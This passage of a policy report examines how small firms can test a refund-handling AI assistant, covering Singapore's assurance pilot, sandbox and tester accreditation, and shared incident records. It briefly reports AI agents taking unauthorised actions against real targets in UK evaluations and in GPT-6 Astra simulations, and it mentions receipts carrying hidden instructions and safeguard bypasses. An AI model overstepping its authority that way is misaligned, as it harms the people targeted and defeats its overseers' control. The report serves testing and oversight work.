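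The correct label for a test example can depend on local law. RabakBench, the test set described in *Lost in Localization* (2025), uses Singapore's categories. Its labelling instructions class a slur about someone's sexuality as an insult, because sexuality isn't a protected trait under those categories, but class a slur about religion as hateful. A retailer in a country that protects both traits would have to relabel the slurs about sexuality before using the test set, or its scores for hateful content would be wrong.

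The Starter Kit lists further test sets that IMDA was still developing in January 2026. It planned to add the Singapore ones to Moonshot during 2026, and the ones for ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, gradually from 2026. IMDA doesn't appear to have announced the release of any of them, and Moonshot's published lists don't include them:

| Test set | Status |
|---|---|
| Facts About Singapore, 276 questions | Released in Moonshot |
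| Singapore Safety Questions, 59 prompts on culturally and legally sensitive situations | Released in Moonshot |
| Statements the government has declared false under Singapore's online falsehoods law | Released in Moonshot |
| RabakBench and SGHateCheck, on undesirable content | Released on GitHub, and suggested by IMDA as a stopgap |
| Singapore facts, law and undesirable content (IMDA's planned sets) | In development in January 2026, no release announced |
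| ASEAN facts and undesirable content | In development in January 2026, no release announced |

Some of the released sets are very small. An application that gave safe answers to all 59 Singapore safety prompts could still fail on about 5% of similar prompts.

AI Verify Foundation's *List of Cookbooks* also includes Tamil language tests, safety questions in Chinese, and safety sets translated into several languages, including French, Japanese and Korean. None of these tests is in Spanish. The retailer can translate a few hundred prompts with a model and ask a Spanish speaker to correct them, but translation alone won't produce the words a Spanish-speaking customer would use to complain about a kettle.

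Public bodies are unlikely to publish a benchmark of one retailer's refund rules. The nearest thing would be a public set of consumer-law questions, such as whether a shop may refuse to refund a faulty product. IMDA says the field lacks benchmarks for particular sectors and local laws. Its list of sector guides covers government, finance, healthcare and law, but not retail.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

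A firm with nobody to apply free documents and software may want to hire a tester. In February 2025 little public information was available about what that involved, so IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot. By May it had matched 17 applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Britain, France and the United States.

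The rules required each application to use a language model, or a similar model that handles images or sound, and to be in use or heading for use. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. It had to examine the application as well as the underlying model, and to run technical tests instead of reviewing paperwork.

The applications were real, but few of them resembled the refund assistant:

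| | Applications, out of 17 | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Already live, at least for some users | 16 | About to launch |
| Open to customers or the public | 5 | Yes |
| Person involved in each case | 12 | Only above $100 |
| Searches documents | 13 | Yes |
| Model directs a series of steps | 3 | Yes |

The risk deployers most often chose to test was inaccuracy. AI Verify Foundation reports that most testers used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Most of the sets were small partly because the participants had spent much of the time deciding what to test and how.

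Many of the exercises took the deployer's and tester's staff a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. A few took several hundred hours. These are the pilot's most useful numbers for a company planning its first test. Participants didn't consistently report what they spent on computing and model use, but the foundation had the impression that those costs weren't significant.

Ten of the testers used their own proprietary software, which suited a short pilot. But a deployer that hires such a firm should ask whether it can keep the test cases, expected answers and grading criteria, which are worth more to it than the report. If it receives only a report, it may have to pay for testing again after the next change to the model or the instructions.

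Other difficulties affected fewer applications. Five had problems with privacy, security or confidentiality, which sometimes kept testers from seeing the system prompt or even the application. Another five had trouble with the speed or reliability of the connection. In three, the same input gave different answers at different times, which made results hard to repeat. The retailer could avoid some of these problems by preparing its test copy and getting its supplier's permission before the tester's paid time begins.

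The foundation's report contradicts itself on a small point. Its table of how the testers graded answers doesn't match the text below:

| Grading method | Applications in the table | Applications in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 14 | 13 |
| Model graders | 13 | 14 |
| Fixed rules | 9 | 10 |

Somebody may have swapped the first two figures in one place, though that wouldn't explain why the third figure differs. The difference hardly matters to a deployer, because both versions show that most testers used people as well as models.

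A bigger limitation is that the organisers didn't ask for the test results. This was probably necessary, since a bank or a hospital would be reluctant to join if a public body could see its failure rates. But it means nobody outside the 17 pairings knows how many failures the testers found, how serious they were or whether the deployers fixed them. The pilot is good evidence of how companies test applications and how long it takes, but it provides no evidence that the testing made them safer.

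To find that out, the organisers would have needed results from before and after the repairs, on fresh test cases. Ideally they would also have compared the participants with similar companies that tested on their own, because deployers that volunteer for outside testing may already be unusually careful. They could have collected these results confidentially and published only aggregate figures, such as the share of serious failures that deployers' own tests had missed.

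### The sandbox

The pilot's participants asked for more shared practice, industry standards, accreditation for testers and better automation. Its first successor was the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. According to IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), it gives deployers guidance and introduces them to testers. The tests run on the deployer's or the tester's own systems, not in an isolated environment as the word "sandbox" usually implies.

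IMDA and the foundation charge nothing for this, but the tester may charge a fee. In 2025 they were working towards paying part of that fee for some deployers, and one condition would be that the testing took place in Singapore. A retailer elsewhere should assume it will pay the full fee.

The sandbox also accepts only applications that add something new to what the organisers already know. In July 2025 that could mean an agent, a risk such as data leakage, or an industry missing from the pilot. The refund assistant would have had a decent case then because it is an agent, but a plain question-answering chatbot, which many small firms have, might not have. This selectiveness makes sense for a programme meant to produce lessons, but it means the sandbox can't serve everyone who needs a tester.

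Results stay confidential between the deployer and the tester, but the deployer has to publish some details, such as the design of the application, the tests, the pass marks and the hours spent. Regulators in Singapore may observe, though a participant can refuse. Participants don't receive a certificate, and regulators aren't expected to promise that an application meets their rules.

The AI Verify Foundation's home page still invites companies to express interest in the sandbox. IMDA also drew on the sandbox when it wrote the agent kit, so later deployers benefit even if they never take part. But, as in the pilot, the organisers don't see the results.

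### Accredited testers

In May 2026 the AI Verify Foundation announced a programme to accredit AI testing firms. Businesses had found it hard to identify capable firms because there was no clear definition of a qualified one, according to the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026).

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes how the foundation accredits firms that test AI. The foundation reviews a firm's track record, finances and capacity, and checks its technical skill against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. Applying is free, which should help small testing firms, but applicants must commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply again.

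AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan became the first five accredited firms in October 2026. All five had been testers in the 2025 pilot, which is reassuring about their experience but also suggests that the list so far contains mostly firms the foundation already knew. AsiaOne reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, encouraged more experienced testers to apply.

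Ng also said that accreditation covers specific kinds of testing and doesn't mean that a firm can test every type of AI system. A firm could be excellent at checking whether a chatbot's answers match its documents but have no experience testing payment tools. So the retailer should ask to see the scope of the accreditation and check that it includes agents. The foundation's published criteria name the January kit, which doesn't cover agents.

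Accreditation does not assess the retailer's application. The foundation states that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. It also states that a test covers only the agreed risks at the time, not later changes, and that integration with other companies' systems may need separate attention. If an employee restores last year's policy page the day after an accredited tester approves the assistant, the test report is out of date.

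An accredited firm can also repeat mistakes in the guidance. A tester who relied on the Starter Kit's 10,000-prompt figure for rare failures could give the retailer far more confidence than the test justifies. Before paying, the retailer should ask how the tester chose the number of cases and what failure rate the test would rule out if it found no failures.

Britain has considered similar schemes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explored ways to raise the quality of AI testing and auditing firms. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, notes that the cost of certification can keep firms out and that standards written while the market is so young may soon be out of date. Singapore's scheme partly addresses both problems by charging no fees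 and requiring annual renewal.

Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that CREST, an international non-profit rather than a public body, now accredits firms that test generative AI systems. Its scheme covers only security weaknesses, such as prompt injection and manipulated document searches. A CREST firm would therefore be a sensible choice for testing how the assistant handles the doctored receipts, but not for checking whether it explains the refund policy correctly.

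### Schemes for regulated sectors and government buyers

Banks and medical companies also don't know what evidence their regulators will accept. Two British regulators help by working with companies during testing.

The Financial Conduct Authority runs AI Live Testing for financial firms that are ready to use an AI system in real markets. The regulator and its technical partner, Advai, work with firms on how to test and monitor their systems. Advai also attacked CheckMate in Singapore's pilot. The first firms joined AI Live Testing in late 2025. Live use reveals things that a test set can't, such as whether customers understand and act on a recommendation, but it exposes customers to any mistakes. A firm in the scheme therefore still needs stopping rules and limits like those the retailer set for its own trial.

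The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has run AI Airlock since 2024 for AI products that count as medical devices. In the programme, companies, the regulator and health-service experts work out how to test for problems that existing rules handle badly, such as a model that invents facts in a summary or gets worse after release. They can do some of this work in simulated settings before any patient is involved.

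Both schemes take small groups of applicants, and neither is open to an ordinary refund assistant. The retailer would probably qualify for AI Live Testing only if it moved into a regulated activity such as lending. The retailer can still read what the regulators publish, and a method for detecting invented facts in medical summaries, for example, may work just as well on refund policies.

The US General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, has an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to improve how agencies evaluate AI before they buy it. An agency with good test methods can turn down a product that fails, which gives suppliers a stronger reason to provide evidence than any voluntary guide does. Private buyers would benefit if suppliers gave them the same evidence, but nothing obliges suppliers to do so. Even with the agreement, an agency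 can't know how a product will behave with documents and permissions that nobody tested.

### What a five-person firm could use this month

Suppose the firm behind the refund assistant has only five employees, one of them a programmer, and the assistant itself is the same as before. In December 2026 the firm could use the following:

| Problem | Public help | What the firm has to supply |
|---|---|---|
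| Doesn't know what to test | Both Starter Kits | The failures it fears most |
| Has no testing software | Moonshot for questions and answers, Inspect for tool calls | A programmer and a test copy of the assistant |
| Has no test cases | Safety and prompt-injection sets in Moonshot | Policy questions, orders, receipts and anything in Spanish |
| Can't grade every answer | Moonshot's model graders | Hand-labelled answers to check them against |
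| Can't tell which testers are competent | Singapore's list of five accredited firms | The fee, and questions about agents |

The firm can start without waiting for anyone's approval, except its supplier's permission for the attacks. If it sets aside 80 hours, about as much as many of the pilot's exercises took, it might spend them like this:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read the two kits and choose the failures to test | 8 |
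| Write 300 policy questions with reference answers, at five minutes each | 25 |
| Connect the test copy to Moonshot and Inspect | 10 |
| Grade the 300 answers by hand, at three minutes each | 15 |
| Attack the twelve routes from an input to an action, at an hour each | 12 |
| Fix the worst problems and retest | 10 |

That is two weeks' work for one person, though the firm should divide it up. The programmer who wrote the assistant's instructions shouldn't also write all the questions, because the same misunderstanding of the policy could end up in both. Whoever answers customers' emails would be a better choice.

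Most of Moonshot's ready-made tests are deliberately left out of the schedule. The firm could run the 900 AILuminate prompts overnight and briefly review the failures the next morning, but it would be a mistake to spend a week improving that score before checking the return deadlines.

If all 300 answers were right, the firm could conclude that the assistant probably misstates the policy in less than 1% of conversations like those in the test. That could still mean almost 200 wrong answers a month. If only 60 of the questions were in Spanish, the failure rate for Spanish speakers could be nearly 5%.

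If the firm can afford only one outside service, it should probably hire a security tester for a day or two to attack the payment tool. Its own staff can recognise a wrong deadline, but they don't have the skills to test the tool with receipts that contain hidden instructions. Until the tester has finished, the firm could lower the refund limit to $20, which costs nothing and cuts the most a thief can take with each refund by 80%.

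The firm will find this harder to keep up after launch. Reading 400 conversations a month takes 20 hours, and every change to the instructions requires another round of tests. Moonshot and Inspect can rerun the cases automatically, but one of the five employees has to read the failures, update the expected answers when the policy changes, and decide whether to switch the assistant off.

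## Model access, shared incident records and the limits of a central body

Even a rich retailer can't test Claude Haiku 5.5 with the supplier's safeguards switched off, because suppliers give that kind of access to very few institutions. It also can't see on its own that its rarest failure is happening at 49 other companies. A central testing body could help with both problems.

### What the institutes can test

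When a deployer sends a model a dangerous request and gets a refusal, the deployer often can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter. The difference matters if somebody later finds a way around the filter. A tester who can switch the filter off can measure how the model behaves without it.

The US centre has this access. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, suppliers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released, and had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated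 terms. The centre now calls itself CAISSI because the federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists four areas of testing: misuse (mainly chemical, biological and cyber), effects on people and society, agents that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. Automated tests take a few days to run. A standard round with some manual work takes one to two weeks, and a full round with expert attackers takes several weeks. At two weeks each, one team could test 26 applications a year, so no central body will test every deployer's chatbot.

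Most of what the institutes publish is of little use to the retailer. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* mainly lists studies of cyberattacks, biology and safeguards, along with a few everyday topics and free tools. Most of the model assessments on NIST's list are of Chinese models.

| Publication | Use for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| UK tests of models' skill at cyberattacks | Almost none |
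| UK benchmark on whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, in five languages | Questions to add to the test set |
| UK finding that the phrasing of a message affects how much a model flatters the user | A reason to reword test cases |
| UK tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough | Cheaper test runs |
| US assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Some, if the retailer is considering either model |

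The public summary of the UK institute's first two years of testing is too general to help anyone choose a supplier. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that testers could bypass every system's safeguards in some way, and that protection varied between companies. The hidden-instruction benchmark that both institutes helped build was more useful to the retailer, because Anthropic published scores for each model.

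More results of that kind would help deployers a lot. The institutes could publish, for each model version, how often hidden instructions succeed with the supplier's filters on and off. Suppliers would have to agree, and they may fear that the rate with filters off would guide attackers. But a rate is much less useful to an attacker than the text of an attack.

### One flaw in fifty firms

Suppose the assistant sometimes refunds the wrong order when a customer uploads two receipts at once. Both orders belong to the customer and qualify for a refund, so the payment software approves the refund. This mistake happens once in 50,000 conversations.

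With 20,000 conversations a month, the retailer can expect 20,000 / 50,000 = 0.4 cases a month, or one every two and a half months. Fifty firms of the same size with the same flaw have a million conversations a month between them, so they can expect 20 cases a month.

Those 20 cases would be thinly spread. If they occur independently, the chance that a given firm has none in a month is e^(−0.4), or 67%. On average:

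| Cases in one month | Firms, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| One | 13 |
| Two or more | 3 |

Thirteen firms would each see one odd refund and probably blame the customer or bad luck, and only three would have reason to suspect a pattern.

The firms also have to notice the failures. If staff catch one failure in ten, the retailer will find one about every two years, while the fifty firms together will find two a month. If firms report half of what they find, a shared record will receive one report a month, and the first match could come after about two months.

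This assumes that all fifty firms have the flaw. If the flaw comes from a software component that only ten use, the record will get one report every five months, and a match will take most of a year. Pooling helps most with flaws in things that many deployers share, such as the model or a popular payment connector. It wouldn't have helped with last year's policy page, which only this retailer had.

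### How a shared record would work

A firm first submits a report, preferably through a common form like FLARE-AI. It includes its monthly number of conversations, which incident databases based on news stories lack.

The firm then takes out anything confidential, ideally before the report leaves the building:

| In the retailer's log | In the shared record |
|---|---|
| Customer's name and two order numbers | "Customer 1", "order 1" and "order 2" |
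| Photographs of the receipts | Two invented receipts that cause the same failure |
| All the retailer's instructions | The lines about matching a receipt to an order |
| Model version, effort level and payment connector | Unchanged |

As in the retailer's own logs, numbered labels keep the two orders distinguishable.

Matching incident records is the hardest part, because one firm may describe a failure as "wrong amount refunded" and another may describe the same failure as "customer complains about missing refund". A model could propose matches by comparing the tool calls and components in the records. A person should then run the first firm's invented receipts through the second firm's test copy. If the receipts don't cause the failure there, the two firms may have different flaws, and a joint warning would lead everyone to look for the wrong cause.

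Next, the body warns the supplier of the faulty component and the deployers that use it. The warning should name the affected versions and a stopgap, such as asking customers to upload one receipt at a time.

Finally, the body publishes a test that other firms can run, including the invented receipts, the expected tool call and the number of runs. Suppose one conversation in 2,500 includes two receipts uploaded by the customer, and the assistant picks the wrong order in one in 20 of those conversations. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure, a firm that didn't know the trigger would need about 150,000 random conversations, while a firm with the published test would need 59 runs.

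### Aviation and software security

Aviation has had a shared incident record since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and alerts people who can fix them. The regulator generally can't use a report to punish whoever sent it, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

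Airlines have one big advantage over deployers because two aircraft of the same type are nearly identical, while two refund assistants built on the same model may have little else in common. But deployers could copy aviation's separation of roles, which lets people tell NASA about a mistake without telling the regulator who made it.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University receives reports of software flaws through a platform called VINCE, then works with the companies that can fix them.

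Even these mature arrangements are struggling, because AI now finds bugs faster than people can process them. In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ended its weekly vulnerability roundups and turned to helping companies prioritise (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). NIST has asked how to modernise its own vulnerability database, and Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to the CVE system. Anyone setting up a new record of AI failures should expect a similarly unmanageable volume of reports, since a model can write a plausible one in seconds.

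### The status of the US clearinghouse

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary arrangement with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and help distribute patches.

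It opened on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions the announcement left open, including who takes part, how long findings stay private, and whether software companies must promise any patches.

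Gold Eagle would not help with the two receipts. It handles software flaws, often ones that AI has discovered, and isn't designed to collect the mistakes of AI applications. It also doesn't take reports of active security incidents, which go through other channels, as the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Deployers could still benefit if Gold Eagle helps fix a bug in software that their applications use.

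A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) collected experts' doubts. Reports come in through VINCE, and Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts. Reports could therefore wait weeks or months. She also thought the Treasury lacked the relationships that researchers and software companies have built with CERT and CISA over decades.

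The legal protection for sharing is uncertain too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats and defences. A stopgap keeps those protections in place only until December 11, 2026, and industry groups want them extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The Act probably wouldn't cover the wrong refunds, because no attacker was involved, so a shared record of AI failures would need its own legal protection.

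### Adviser or inspector

Both institutes depend on cooperation. In August 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but didn't rule out a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The US executive order has a section that sets up voluntary early access and states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence for new models. Senators Cantwell and Rounds have since urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

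The best argument for making the central body an adviser is that suppliers and deployers would be more open with it. A supplier takes a risk when it hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, and it may hand over less to a body that can fine it. The retailer would likewise report its wrong refunds much more readily to an adviser than to an inspector.

A central body that can only advise can't make a supplier follow its advice or provide a model, and the suppliers that refuse may be those that most need testing. It also needs suppliers' continued cooperation, which gives it a reason to soften its public criticism of them. The UK institute has still published unflattering results. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

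The institutes could settle much of the debate over compulsory testing by publishing how many serious problems they found before release, how many the supplier fixed in time, and how often suppliers refused access or granted it too late. If suppliers fix nearly everything and seldom refuse access, compulsory powers would add little; otherwise, the case for keeping testing voluntary is weak. A country that makes testing compulsory could also check whether suppliers become less open afterwards.

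For the incident record, though, nobody has to choose. Aviation has both an inspector and a confidential record, in separate organisations.

### Public testers or a private market

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing a great job of coordinating vulnerabilities and that the government didn't need to step in. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard have started their own projects. Private firms can also hire faster than governments. For ordinary applications, a market can supply hundreds of testers, while an institute might supply one team.

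Moussouris saw value in a public clearinghouse if it confirmed findings, merged duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. A company has little reason to do this for its competitors' customers. Governments also know which weaknesses hostile states are looking for. A tester paid by a deployer may worry about losing that customer.

Pollution auditing provides decent evidence on that last point. Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 on auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories usually chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. A public body could pay private AI testers in the same way, which would keep the market's capacity and remove much of the conflict of interest.

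Somebody could compare the two kinds of tester directly by planting known flaws in copies of twenty applications, giving the copies to both, and recording the share of flaws each found, the number of false alarms and the price. Moussouris wanted Gold Eagle to establish a baseline at the start, because without one nobody would know whether its coordination had helped.

### National security or everyday failures

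The institutes have good reasons to concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. A single failure there could kill many people, and the tests need some secret information that only governments hold. The UK institute also tries not to duplicate others' work. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that the most informative evaluations may be expensive. Assigning analysts to study refunds would also leave fewer to work on weapons and cyberattacks.

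Everyday failures are already happening, and nobody is pooling reports of them. A firm that loses $40 each time the assistant refunds the wrong order loses an average of $16 a month, too little to justify an investigation. The other 49 firms are in the same position, so the flaw could go unfixed for years.

A government might still reasonably decline to pay for the shared record, because the fifty firms together lose only $800 a month. If one analyst costs $10,000 a month, the record would have to prevent the losses from about 13 such flaws at a time just to cover that salary. Far fewer would be enough if thousands of firms shared the component, or if the failure leaked addresses or produced advice to use dangerous products.

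A one-year trial in a single industry would provide better numbers than these invented ones. Fifty retailers could share reports, and the organisers would count the flaws they identified by matching reports before any single retailer did, the losses this prevented, and the staff time that they and the retailers spent. If the trial found only a few flaws that cost retailers little, the money should stay with national security.

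### Certificates and bad advice

A buyer can use a certificate without understanding the tests behind it. The five-person firm can't judge whether a software company tested its refund assistant properly, but a certificate from a public body would at least show that someone competent had checked. Companies that want the certificate would also have a reason to fix their products.

A buyer may think that a certificate covers more than it does. Two years ago the UK institute thought the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. Tests have improved since then, but a certificate still describes one set-up on one date, and the buyer will change that set-up by connecting the product to its own documents. Singapore avoids some of this problem by accrediting testers instead of applications, though a hurried buyer may not notice the difference.

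A public body could test whether certification reduces failures overall by offering it to a random half of the companies that apply, then running the same new tests on all the companies' AI products a year later. It should also check whether certified companies review fewer of their users' conversations with those products. If certified companies have fewer failures and keep monitoring, the certificate is worth having. Until someone runs this trial, certificates should state the exact set-up tested, the tests used and an expiry date.

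A central body's advice can also be wrong, and its mistakes reach every firm at once. The Starter Kit's mistaken figure of 10,000 prompts is a mild example. Suppose the body tells fifty firms to accept only one receipt per message, and their assistants then turn away customers whose claims need two. The customers will complain to the firms, which will want to blame the body.

Making the body pay for such mistakes would probably lead it to issue vague warnings or none, but if it never pays, it risks only its reputation. The US executive order gives nobody enforceable rights against the government, so a company couldn't rely on it to claim compensation for a bad patch. Protection for honest mistakes seems reasonable as long as the body publishes its evidence and corrects errors quickly. Either way, the deployer should run the test supplied with the warning and its own tests of valid claims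 before adopting the suggested fix.

### A store of unrepaired flaws

Moussouris argued that an attacker would have no need to break into more than a thousand projects if one database held all their unrepaired flaws. Central testers can also cause harm themselves. In 2026, AI agents in one of the UK institute's cyber evaluations took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this and has since tightened its security.

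The record could store only the component, the type of trigger and the result, while each firm keeps its own doctored receipt until the body finds a match. Matching would be slower and less accurate, but a thief would get a list of weak spots instead of working attacks.

How long to keep a flaw secret depends on whether attackers usually find it before the fix arrives. Cybersecurity Dive cites a finding from the security company Mandiant that patches for ordinary software came an average of seven days after exploits. If that is also true of AI applications, waiting for the fix protects few people, and the body should send deployers a stopgap at once. Nobody has measured this for AI applications yet, but a shared record could supply the data if it included the dates of each report, the first known attack and the supplier's fix.
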